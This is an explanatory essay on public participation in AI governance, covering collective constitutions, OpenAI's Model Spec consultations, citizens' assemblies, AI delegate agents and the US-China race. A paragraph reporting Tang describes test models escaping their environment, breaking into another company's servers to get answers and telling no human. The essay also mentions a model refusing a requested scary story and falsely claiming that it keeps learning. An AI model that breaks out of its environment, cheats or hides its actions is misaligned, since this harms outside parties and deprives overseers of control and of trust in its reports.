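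The public's model was also worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions. Its answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to take a side more often. People with strong opinions may still want a chatbot to be impartial.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other said it had no view. Some of the public's rules had odder effects:

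- Asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused. Its constitution told it to choose the response that was "least scary", although another rule favoured going along with the conversation "without filter".
- Asked whether it could learn new things, it said it was continuously learning and improving. The other model correctly said that its knowledge did not change with new experiences. The public's model had a rule in favour of responses that showed learning and improvement.

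People who voted for that last rule probably wanted a chatbot that improved, rather than one that claimed to. The researchers designed these questions to bring out differences, so the results don't show how often such responses would occur in ordinary use. They also had no way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution. The effect of a rule written by the public therefore still depends on wording and training that participants can't foresee.

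The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) judged the experiment a success and hoped that developers would use such processes for their main models. Anthropic later did so to a small extent by adding a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

In 2025, OpenAI used a different method to compare its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices. They did not read the Spec or vote on rules.

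OpenAI had selected the requests in advance. They covered 12 sections of the Spec, on subjects such as fairness, expressing uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Another came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued.

Participants also rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own, but no other participant saw the criteria they wrote. On Polis in 2023, hundreds of strangers could vote for a participant's suggestion. OpenAI's exercise gave participants no way to gather support for an idea, and each idea applied only to the request they were considering.

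To measure how much people agreed with the Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That figure probably slightly overstates how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training.

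An average also hides disagreement among the participants. In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers by the criteria people had written and rated, then asked 982 people to rank them. A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores were better at predicting the combined ranking of everyone who had judged a request, getting about three-quarters of the comparisons right.

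Summaries can also leave out the disputes. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer avoid religious commentary, and another was that it include relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues' shorter version of the criteria keeps at most four compatible ones for each request, and it omits both of these. They say this version often reflects the group's dominant views, and they also published the full set.

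### What OpenAI changed and refused to change

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into changes to the Spec. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' comments supported them. In the other, an AI model wrote the proposals and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher could pick up subtler points, such as participants' wish for a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, while the automated method could handle far more responses.

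Staff then reviewed the proposals. They considered participants' preferences along with safety policy, product changes under way and whether a model could reliably do what people wanted.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to content about any politician, party or campaign. The change makes the rule clearer but does not much alter what it permits.

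OpenAI did not adopt two proposals for larger changes. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because someone could use such content to target individuals on a large scale. A large share wanted the chatbot to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was willing to allow this in principle but postponed the change to do more work on safeguards first.

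The refusal on political content was reasonable. Someone who ranks four answers to one request can't see what happens when a campaign sends millions of different messages to millions of voters, and OpenAI acknowledges that its study didn't ask people to consider such effects. That was also a good reason to go back to the participants, explain the danger and ask again, which OpenAI didn't do. It also didn't show participants the final wording of the changes it adopted, an omission it lists among the study's limitations.

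OpenAI did give public reasons for both decisions, which has been rare in other company processes. It had also said that it was less likely to change rules that stood higher in its hierarchy. In the changes described here, the public had the most influence when it helped OpenAI express an existing principle more clearly.

### Anthropic's constitution of January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its family of models. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself, but without input from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. She wants Anthropic to open the next version to their input, so she has a reason to stress the omission.

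Anthropic had consulted users about other things. In 2025 its AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 of them, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took a week and reached about 80 times as many people as the 2023 experiment. Landemore cites them as proof that Anthropic could consult people on this scale, not as part of how it wrote the constitution.

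The interviews and the 2023 experiment gave people different kinds of influence. In 2023, participants voted on possible rules, and a published formula determined which ones the researchers used in training. People interviewed about their hopes can bring up almost anything, but the company decides what to do with their answers. The interviews also left out people who don't use Claude, some of whom avoid it because they object to AI.

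### OpenAI's Model Spec in 2026

The public has a larger, though still limited, role in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems found inside the company, new policies and new products. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback.

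Publishing the Spec is useful in itself, because users can check whether OpenAI intended a chatbot's strange behavior and critics can argue about particular sentences. But unlike employees, members of the public who propose a change are only sending in a comment and don't take part in the process that decides on it.

The same article contains a good argument for involving more people. OpenAI's staff use it to explain why even a very intelligent model needs written guidance: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics and values. If that is true of AI models, it is also true of the people who build them, so they have reason to consult others about those tradeoffs.

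OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its five underlying values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

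According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them; developers direct their own applications within those boundaries; and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain. Each user therefore has a lot of control over their own conversations and can, for example, ask for blunter answers. But users have no collective vote that could move a boundary, even if many of them think it is in the wrong place.

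People who never use the model have even less influence, though its answers may affect them. Under the value of care, models should consider the circumstances of people their work affects. That may well protect someone whose landlord or employer uses ChatGPT, but it doesn't give them a say in the rules.

The new Spec also drops much of the old guidance on style. This could matter for public participation, because many of the rules that Americans wrote in 2023 were about making a chatbot friendly, polite, clear and concise. If companies leave more of the style to a model's judgement, the remaining rules will be about safety and conflicts between values, and those rules are harder to write and agree on.

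### Model behaviour and the pace of development

Rules about AI behaviour cover much more than manners. A rule on political persuasion, for example, could affect an election. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids models to help create biological or nuclear weapons, and no user or developer can override this. A public that could write rules at that level would have considerable power over catastrophic risk. The document also says that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. But only OpenAI can issue the top-level rules, and it had said that public input was least likely to change those.

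Even if the public had complete control over such a document, the company would still make the biggest decisions about AI. Anthropic could follow all 75 of the public's principles and still train a model ten times as large next year. The principles cover how a model should answer, but not whether its developer should build a more powerful one, how long to test it or when to release it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not address a company's organisational and governance decisions, and they worry that it could distract people from those decisions.

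A rule about behaviour could slow development if a company's models had to meet it before release. If the public wrote a rule against deceiving users and required models to follow it in 99.9% of test cases, a company whose new model followed it in only 98% would have to delay the release. OpenAI already publishes tests of how well its models follow the Spec, so a condition like this would be possible, though people would argue about the tests. At present the Spec is a target. OpenAI says the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that current models don't fully comply.

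Neither exercise let participants set such a condition. Someone who thought in 2023 that Anthropic should slow down could have said so on Polis, but that statement could not have become one of the 75 rules. The researchers turned every rule into a way of comparing two chatbot answers, and a demand for slower development can't be used to choose between them.

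## Objections from speed, expertise and scale

People who want slower AI development have to pursue it through something other than a chatbot's rules. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that the choice should go through democratic processes, by which it seems to mean elected governments. Critics object to using a citizens' assembly instead, arguing that it would be too slow, that the subject is too technical or too secret, and that a few hundred people can't speak for billions.

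### Whether an assembly can keep up

Events in AI can move faster than a deliberative assembly can be organised. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, describes how Coxon's warning about extinction spread in early September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators inspect the company's work permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon did the same. A newly commissioned assembly would barely have had time to send out invitations by then. The Irish assembly spent five weekends on a single clause of the constitution, and the referendum came about a year later. Alice Siu, who runs such processes at Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, wrote in Tech Policy Press in 2025 that AI policy is often so complex, and changes so fast, that everyday perspectives are hard to capture.

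Most of the delay comes from setting up an assembly and then waiting for politicians to respond. The discussion itself can be short. Members of the Snohomish County assembly gave about 25 hours each. When Taiwan wanted advice on deepfake scam adverts, it chose 447 people by lottery and put them in 44 online rooms, and software summarised their proposals the same day. A permanent body like the one in Ostbelgien already has staff, rules and a way to recruit members, so it could probably take up a new question within weeks.

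An assembly's answers can also outlast the models that prompted them. Leicht pointed out that a rule for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations may be out of date in two years. A judgement about how much risk of mass death to accept in return for faster medical progress still applies after a company releases its next model. Assemblies would do better to set limits of that kind and let engineers keep the measurements up to date. Legislatures are slow too, since the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The objection from speed is strongest when a government calls an assembly only after something has gone wrong.

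### Dividing the work into four tasks

A post from August 2026, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, answers the objection about expertise by dividing AI governance into four tasks and giving assemblies only some of them.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State values and how much risk to accept | An assembly | This is a judgement about what society wants, and there is time to make it carefully |
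| Diagnose a technical incident | Specialists | The work is urgent, needs expert knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share |
| Choose an emergency response | Officials, within limits an assembly has set in advance | Somebody has to act quickly, but the public should know the bounds beforehand |
| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | An assembly | Members can compare what officials did with the values and limits stated earlier |

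The post argues that an assembly's slowness is an advantage when setting limits and a danger during an emergency. It does not claim that ordinary people are incapable of understanding an incident. Dividing the work this way is sensible, and it would give assemblies more power than it first appears to, because an assembly that sets the limits for an emergency influences the response without having to meet during it.

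Questions about AI don't come already sorted into technical ones and ones about acceptable risk, and the post doesn't say who should sort them. Tang describes an incident from 2026 in which a model that OpenAI was testing got out of its test environment to find the answers and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents worked together, and none of them tried to tell a human. How they got out is a question for engineers, but whether OpenAI should have been running such tests with those safeguards is a question about acceptable risk. According to Tang, OpenAI admitted in its own report that models had cheated before, and that this case came to light only because it had harmed an outsider. Until then, OpenAI could treat the cheating as an internal technical problem, and nothing had prompted an outside body to ask whether it was more than that.

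Limits set in advance have the same weakness. Suppose an assembly has decided that a company must stop testing any model that breaks into an outside system until a regulator agrees to let it resume. An agent then finds a password online and uses it to log in to another firm's server. The company calls this a software fault, asks its engineers to diagnose it and carries on testing. If the company also decides what counts as breaking in, the assembly's limit does not stop the testing.

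Someone other than the organisation under scrutiny therefore has to decide which incidents are purely technical. A regulator could do this, provided that companies had to record every incident they classed that way. Assembly members could later open any entry and reclassify it. That would be too late to change the response to that incident, but the next company would know that its classification could be overturned. In doubtful cases, the stricter rule could apply until someone settled the classification.

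Secrecy makes the review harder, though not impossible. Juries in some countries already hear secret evidence in closed court. A small group of assembly members could examine an incident report under similar rules and publish a verdict without the dangerous details. But the government would probably want to vet those members first, which would give it a chance to remove people it expected to be critical.

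### Sampling eight billion people

A global assembly's small size is not in itself a good reason to dismiss its conclusions. If 500 people are a truly random sample, the share who answer yes to a yes-or-no question will usually be within about 4.4 percentage points of the share in the whole population, whether that population is eight million or eight billion. Real assemblies fall short of truly random sampling because most people who are invited decline.

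The number of members matters more for who gets heard. A global assembly of 500 with seats in proportion to population would have roughly 89 members from India, 86 from China, 21 from the United States and four from Britain. Many small countries would have none. Four people can't convey the range of opinion in Britain, and a country without a member would have little reason to respect the result. Organisers could reserve seats for small countries, but each person in a large country would count for less.

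Even an accurate sample of the public does not gain the right to decide for everyone else by being accurate, as Lafont argues about national assemblies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises much of the research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation. It calls for more attention to lasting publics, the large groups whose shared views influence what people do together. An assembly can reach a careful conclusion without changing how the wider public thinks or acts.

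Some people hope AI can remove the need for a small sample. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) argues that software can overcome the limits of groups of tens or hundreds by summarising huge numbers of contributions. Such software can help organisers read more replies, but more replies don't make up for the absence of people who never respond.

Suppose a quarter of the world's adults use chatbots, and 60% of these users want faster AI development, compared with 40% of everyone else. Support among all adults would be 45%, but a consultation of 500 million users would put it at 60%, and consulting twice as many users would not correct the error.

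### Landemore's three tiers

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed governing AI with the help of randomly chosen citizens. Landemore still thinks that, given a few years, the best course would be to hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be that much time, she proposed a three-tier plan in August 2026, so that something would exist even if the later tiers never happened.

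In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to consult the world. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and Google's and Meta's assistants each had about as many or more monthly users. The chatbots would ask people what, "if anything", they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, who should govern it and by what principles. AI models would then turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. Landemore wants the results broken down by region so that the draft shows disagreements instead of an average. For example, she thinks Western respondents may stress individual privacy, while many in Africa and India may put development and control of their own data first.

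In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They could correct the models' reasons for each recommendation and replace recommendations they rejected. This would take longer to organise, but less time than meeting in person.

The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace everything done so far. Landemore would like the United Nations to convene the global assembly, partly so that technology companies would not end up owning a process they started.

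These questions are much more open than those in the company forums. Someone who wants no AI at all could say so without first having to dispute the wording. But no human could read hundreds of millions of replies, so the models that summarise them would have great power over which ideas reached the draft. Respondents would get real control over the agenda only in the second tier, when they could see what the draft had left out and put it back.

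Landemore concedes several of the plan's weaknesses. The users of a few chatbots are not a representative sample of humanity, so the first draft would have limited legitimacy. The models would not be neutral either. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 advanced models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models often expressed values more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society. Left unchecked, such models could write the views of one narrow culture into a document meant to represent the world.

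She also worries that outsiders could not see how public input became a draft, since one company's model would produce both the text and the reasons for it. Several models arguing with one another might leave a record of which positions they had considered and dropped. But the same few companies would still control the models. (Kevin Frazier's answer to the question of who should oversee such documents is a People's AI Constitution Council, which Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, leaves for others to work out in detail.)

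Landemore defends an unrepresentative first draft by arguing that most early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations corrected this without scrapping the constitutions. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the United States took more than 130 years to guarantee women the vote, while her plan starts from the fear that there is very little time. If AI develops as fast as she fears, the first draft might be the only one that matters, and the people it left out would never be included. Her plan works best if there is more time than she expects, because the later tiers could then correct the first draft.

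Another objection concerns who would run a global deliberation. Landemore addresses her appeal to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by name, and admits it is strange that they are best placed to hold one. She advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. That experience could equally be a reason not to depend on the company again.

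The finished constitution would not be legally binding, but countries that refused to take part might lose some diplomatic credibility, as well as access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She accepts that many signatories violate the declaration every day.

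### Agents that speak for people

Anthis and colleagues go further than Landemore's first tier, since their AI agents argue on people's behalf as well as collecting their opinions. Their November 2026 paper suggests that these agents could make two of the usual objections easier to answer. An agent can join more discussions than a person has time for. It could also discuss subjects that a person would need a lot of training to understand, or use private information that a company or government can't readily share.

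The researchers ran 5,947 of their budget discussions among agents representing simulated people to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how close each simulated person's preferred budget was to the group's final one. For example, if someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among the four priorities and the group gave 25 to each, the score would be 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the money would have to move to make the two budgets match.

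In one experiment, each agent received randomly varied instructions. Agents did better when they wrote at length, cooperated less, spoke later and stated the percentages they wanted, though exaggerating those percentages helped less than stating them plainly. It made no difference whether an agent told personal stories or argued logically. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 did better than the others, and those based on Mistral Large did worse. A fair public process would therefore have to give everyone the same model and the same number of words.

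The researchers had to drop another 53 discussions, less than 1% of the total, because models refused to discuss biological research. Such refusals could be a serious problem for a process about catastrophic risk. Engineered diseases are one of the main subjects there, and the model representing a citizen may refuse to discuss them even if the citizen wants to.

The 746 real people gave an average of 7.6 out of 10 to speaking for themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent and 6.1 to the single AI model, on a scale starting at 1. They rated sending an agent almost as fair as taking part, and the small difference could have been due to chance. They generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but one participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", and another complained of having no agency after a short interview. Four-fifths were at least moderately worried that somebody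 could manipulate such a system.

These ratings show that people find agents acceptable, but not that agents represent them well in a real dispute. The budgets had no real consequences, and none of the topics involved the specialist training or secret information that agents are supposed to help people deal with. Secret information would also make agents harder to judge. If an agent changed its position because of something its owner was not allowed to know, the owner couldn't tell whether it had made a good decision or given in.

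The main objection is that simulated citizens are not participants. In the essay series by Barry and colleagues, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace genuine participation with algorithmic versions of citizens' voices. Tang, who promotes AI tools for public meetings, also says there is no need to rush towards "autonomous in-silico conversation" and prefers to record the results of good human discussions for others to use.

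The objection is stronger against some uses than others. The agents in the 5,947 discussions represented nobody, so those discussions can test software but couldn't give a policy any democratic support. An agent that has interviewed a real person does represent that person's views, but the person misses much of the purpose of deliberation, such as hearing an unexpected argument and changing their mind. In the study, people's own budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part directly and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. That difference is small, but people who take part directly can also refuse the question, which these agents could not do.

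Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. One cautious use would be for agents to prepare a discussion and for the people they represent to approve, change or reject the outcome. Someone with two jobs might find that far more useful than an invitation to spend six weekends in an assembly.

### The race as a stag hunt

In September 2026, a month after Landemore published her three-tier plan, she and Tang discussed how fast AI should be built. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that the pace should ease, and Elon Musk had agreed, but none of them could safely stop alone. A race between the United States and China underlies the race between companies. It gives American companies and officials their main argument against binding rules, which is that China will win if America slows down.

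People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, and then the others get nothing. All of them would rather have the stag, so they leave only if they stop trusting one another to stay.

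In this example, two countries each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented numbers for the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

If the first country thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will slow down, slowing down is worth 5 on average and racing is worth 5.5, so it races, even though it would much prefer that both slow down. At 60%, slowing down is worth 6 and racing 5.8, so it slows down. The break-even point is about 57%. A small increase in trust can therefore change the outcome without anyone punishing a country that races.

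More rivals make this harder. If any one of five rivals could ruin the slowdown, a country needs to be almost 90% sure that each of them won't.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the race needs assurance rather than a world government. This requires verification, so that each side can check what the others are doing, and a witness they all believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are a start on verification. But the companies would engage them and define the limits the evaluators check, which wouldn't satisfy a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of companies and national governments, could supply the missing credibility.

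### From a witness to restraint

An assembly can't detect a hidden training run, so it would depend on inspectors with access to data centres in both countries. Much of the equipment they would need does not exist. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of AI progress. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Assemblies are best suited to setting limits and reviewing conduct, so one could still decide what the inspectors should look for, help to choose them and judge whether each country had kept its word.

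Both sides would also have to trust the assembly. Welp (2026) argues in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* that assemblies don't restore trust even within a country. The difficulties are greater between hostile countries. Organisers would need the Chinese government's help to recruit people in China, and American officials would then doubt that those members could speak freely. Chinese officials would ask who was paying. They would also notice that Landemore has advised OpenAI and that Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador, which would probably be enough to discredit the plan in Beijing. Other organisers might do better with the same idea.

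Even a witness everyone trusted would help only if the race is a stag hunt. Suppose one government values winning at 12 instead of 7. Racing is then better for it whether the other side slows down (12 against 10) or not (4 against 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma that Landemore and Tang wanted to rule out, and that government would have no reason to slow down even if it had reliable news that its rival had done so.

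Some evidence suggests that the American government sees the race this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown, and that Trump told reporters "whoever wins AI, wins." He may have said this to strengthen his negotiating position, and he also said that guardrails were possible. But if he means it, he first needs to be convinced that a country could win the race and still lose control of what it had built, so evidence about the danger would matter more to him than evidence about China.

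The other way to change his calculation is to penalise racing. A penalty worth 3 would reduce the value of winning from 12 to 9, less than the 10 for a joint slowdown, and a trusted witness could then change his decision. Tang seemed to recognise this a week or so before the joint article appeared, writing that voluntary promises let an unconstrained rival pull ahead and that breaking the deadlock "takes shared rules". Tang's example was the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which set a date for ending the use of harmful chemicals and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The loss of chips and joint research in Landemore's August plan would work similarly. But only governments and companies can impose such penalties, and they include the two governments that most need restraining.

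An assembly might have more effect through domestic politics. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. Members of an assembly could say what they wanted to slow down, for how long, and what they would give up to do so.

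Those details matter, because "slow down" can mean many things. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) covers a Japanese television interview in which Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation software is known to be safe and should speed up, while computing power meant for systems beyond anyone's understanding should go to safer uses. Somebody would have to decide which systems belong in the second group, and an assembly could at least state how much uncertainty is too much. Its verdict would put pressure on politicians who face elections, but much less on the Chinese government.

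Washington and Beijing can also talk without an assembly. The Center for American Progress urged them to use a dialogue planned for September to discuss their worries about losing control of AI and ways to moderate its pace, though it did not expect a treaty. If such talks ever produced limits, the two governments would probably send their own inspectors first, because they would trust them more than 500 strangers. The public would then have a say only if one of the governments asked it what the limits should be.

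## Campaigning for deliberation

Governments and AI companies rarely ask the public how fast AI should develop, so people who want a citizens' assembly on the question may have to campaign for one. This can look contradictory, because campaigners have already decided what should happen and apply pressure to get it, while people who deliberate should listen to their opponents and be ready to change their minds. Political theorists have argued for 25 years about whether the same person can honestly do both.

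### Young's activist and deliberative democrat

Iris Marion Young's "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001), later published in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (Young, 2014), is a debate between two invented characters. The deliberative democrat thinks people who disagree should exchange reasons until they find a policy they can all accept. The activist also wants justice, but he prefers pickets, boycotts and sit-ins to meetings with the people he blames for injustice. He thinks powerful officials have no reason to meet him and would steer the discussion if they did meet him.

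She accuses him of behaving like any other interest group and of being unreasonable. He replies that he gives up time and money for a cause he doesn't expect to gain from, and that he can justify his tactics to anyone who asks. He uses slogans and jokes because arguments alone rarely get attention.

His first objection is to deliberation behind closed doors. In 1999 trade officials from around the world met in Seattle, largely in private, to negotiate rules that would affect billions of people, while thousands protested outside. The deliberative democrat can easily answer this objection and would probably join the protest, because her theory also requires meetings to be public and to represent everyone affected.

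Opening meetings to the public doesn't satisfy the activist, because people with money, time and connections still dominate the discussion. In the 1990s Oregon consulted the public about its health programme for people on low incomes, but critics found that most participants were white, middle-class and healthy. Before the Seattle meeting, trade officials hastily arranged a session for non-governmental organisations. Some who attended found the agenda already set and spent most of the time listening to speeches. The deliberative democrat agrees that these are serious faults, but she would take part and try to persuade the organisers to spend money on reaching the people who were missing, since protest can expose a problem without producing a remedy.

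The activist's next example is harder for the deliberative democrat to answer. After a 1996 federal law cut back Americans' rights to welfare, well-meaning county officials create an advisory council and offer seats to an anti-poverty group. The group declines after a few weeks' thought. The council could choose where to put welfare offices, but not how many to open. It could discuss how best to run childcare assistance, but not who qualifies or how much money there is. The group would rather put pressure on the state legislature, which can change those things. Young thinks the deliberative democrat can answer this well only by helping to create forums where people can question the basic arrangements, most of which would have to be outside official policymaking. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't build AI agents at all would have the same reason to turn down a seat at Meta's forum on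 how agents should behave.

Even an open forum might disappoint the activist, because its members may share assumptions they have never noticed. For example, people who disagree about the causes of poverty still tend to assume that the solution is to make poor people fit for the job market. They could sincerely agree on a policy that reflects unequal power. The activist therefore uses films, songs and mockery to make people question what they take for granted. Young finds that most deliberative theory cannot detect this kind of distortion. She makes an exception for James Bohman, who judges a process partly by whether groups can start discussions of their own problems as well as join existing ones.

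Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, raises objections to activism in return. One obvious objection is that people who refuse to talk to their opponents are less likely to discover their own mistakes. This matters a great deal with AI because campaigners disagree about the facts. Someone who expects extinction and someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy can each accuse the other of repeating what suits the powerful, and neither will learn much about who is right by marching.

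Young thinks democracy needs both activities, although people usually can't do both at once. She writes that the best response is to "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them" (quoted in Drake 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*).

### When to stop talking and start marching

*Deliberation Before the Revolution* (Fung 2005) offers a way to choose between them. Fung's model is civil disobedience, in which people who respect the law break it reluctantly to correct a serious injustice. He rejects both the idea that people who believe in deliberation should only ever use persuasion, which he calls "unilateral political disarmament", and the idea that they may behave like everyone else until society becomes fair.

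Under Fung's rules, a campaigner assumes that opponents will discuss the matter in good faith until they prove otherwise. To bring about a fairer discussion, the campaigner tries persuasion first, then applies pressure only in proportion to the opponents' refusal. If poorer people are missing from a meeting because they can't afford to attend, the campaigner helps them take part. If participants claim to support deliberation but ignore its decisions, the campaigner may publish the proceedings of a closed committee or organise a demonstration.

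So people can march for a citizens' assembly without hypocrisy, provided they have already asked for one and been refused or ignored. But Fung also expects them to tolerate substantial imperfections in both the process and its results. A campaigner who demands an assembly and then rejects its first answer has broken that rule.

### Judging the system as a whole

*A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (Fung, Mansbridge, Thompson and five other theorists, 2012) proposes judging a democracy as a system whose parts divide the work. On this view, a march can force a neglected subject onto the agenda without itself being a careful discussion, because an assembly can then study the subject and a legislature can vote on it. Even a protest that interrupts a hearing may improve the system if the hearing had left out the people it affected.

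Campaigning for deliberation suits AI well. A PauseAI march can show a politician that people are worried, but not how much medical progress they would give up for a pause. A citizens' assembly can work that out, but it has little power to make the politician listen.

Judging the whole system risks excusing the failings of one part by pointing to another. A company could say that its forum need not let participants object to a product, because protesters are free to do that outside. A division of labour works only if the parts are connected, so the protesters' complaint has to reach the forum, and the forum's answer has to reach the decision-makers.

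Some critics want research on AI and democracy to look beyond assemblies to lasting groups, such as unions and parties. They point out that when an assembly's members go home, nobody is left to defend their recommendations or bargain over them. Most people enter politics through a group with interests of its own. Members of such groups learn to compromise because they will have to deal with one another again.

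David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the debate over an algorithm for deciding which patients in American hospitals should get donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but they had to make room for patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of what was fair. After about ten years, the debate produced a formula that not everyone liked but most of those involved could accept.

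In Minnesota, a coalition called ISAIAH brings together churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural groups. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some of its rural members approved. Leaders who had been meeting every month negotiated a way to stay together, whereas a group of strangers who had met for five weekends would probably have split. The next year the leaders helped pass a large package of social laws in a state senate with a one-seat majority.

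In both examples, non-experts gained real influence over decisions because they had a stake in the subject and stayed long enough to learn about it. But lasting groups leave out people nobody has organised, and ten years is a long time to wait for a rule about AI. The critics accept that citizens' juries can play a smaller, supporting role. A permanent body such as Ostbelgien's also partly meets their objection, because a council remains after each assembly ends. Members of the French climate convention seem to have felt the need for one, since they formed an association to defend their proposals.

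### Protests that led to assemblies

France's yellow vest protests began in November 2018 against a planned rise in fuel tax, which would have fallen hardest on people who depended on their cars. The government dropped the increase within weeks. In January 2019 President Macron opened a national debate, with local meetings and written submissions. The Gilets citoyens, a group of yellow vest protesters and environmental campaigners, pressed him to add an assembly chosen by lottery, and he announced the climate convention in April. He probably would not have given 150 members of the public so much influence over climate policy without the protests.

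But many yellow vests had wanted a referendum that citizens could start themselves, on a law of their choice. This would have let anyone who could collect enough signatures set the agenda. The government instead gave them an assembly with a target it had already chosen.

Extinction Rebellion, founded in Britain in 2018, demanded from the start that the government create a citizens' assembly on climate and follow its decisions. In April 2019 its supporters blocked roads and a bridge in London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests. Two months later, six committees of the House of Commons announced the assembly that met in 2020. The protests were probably not the only reason, since Ireland had recently shown politicians that an assembly could handle a difficult subject.

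Extinction Rebellion had also demanded that Britain cut its net emissions to zero by 2025. The assembly's 108 members were instead asked how to do it by 2050, the date already in law, and they could only give advice, not make the binding decisions the campaigners wanted. The campaigners' demands also conflicted with each other, because if citizens were to decide how fast Britain should act, Extinction Rebellion should not have fixed the date for them. It could reply that science required 2025, but how much hardship to accept for faster cuts is a question of value.

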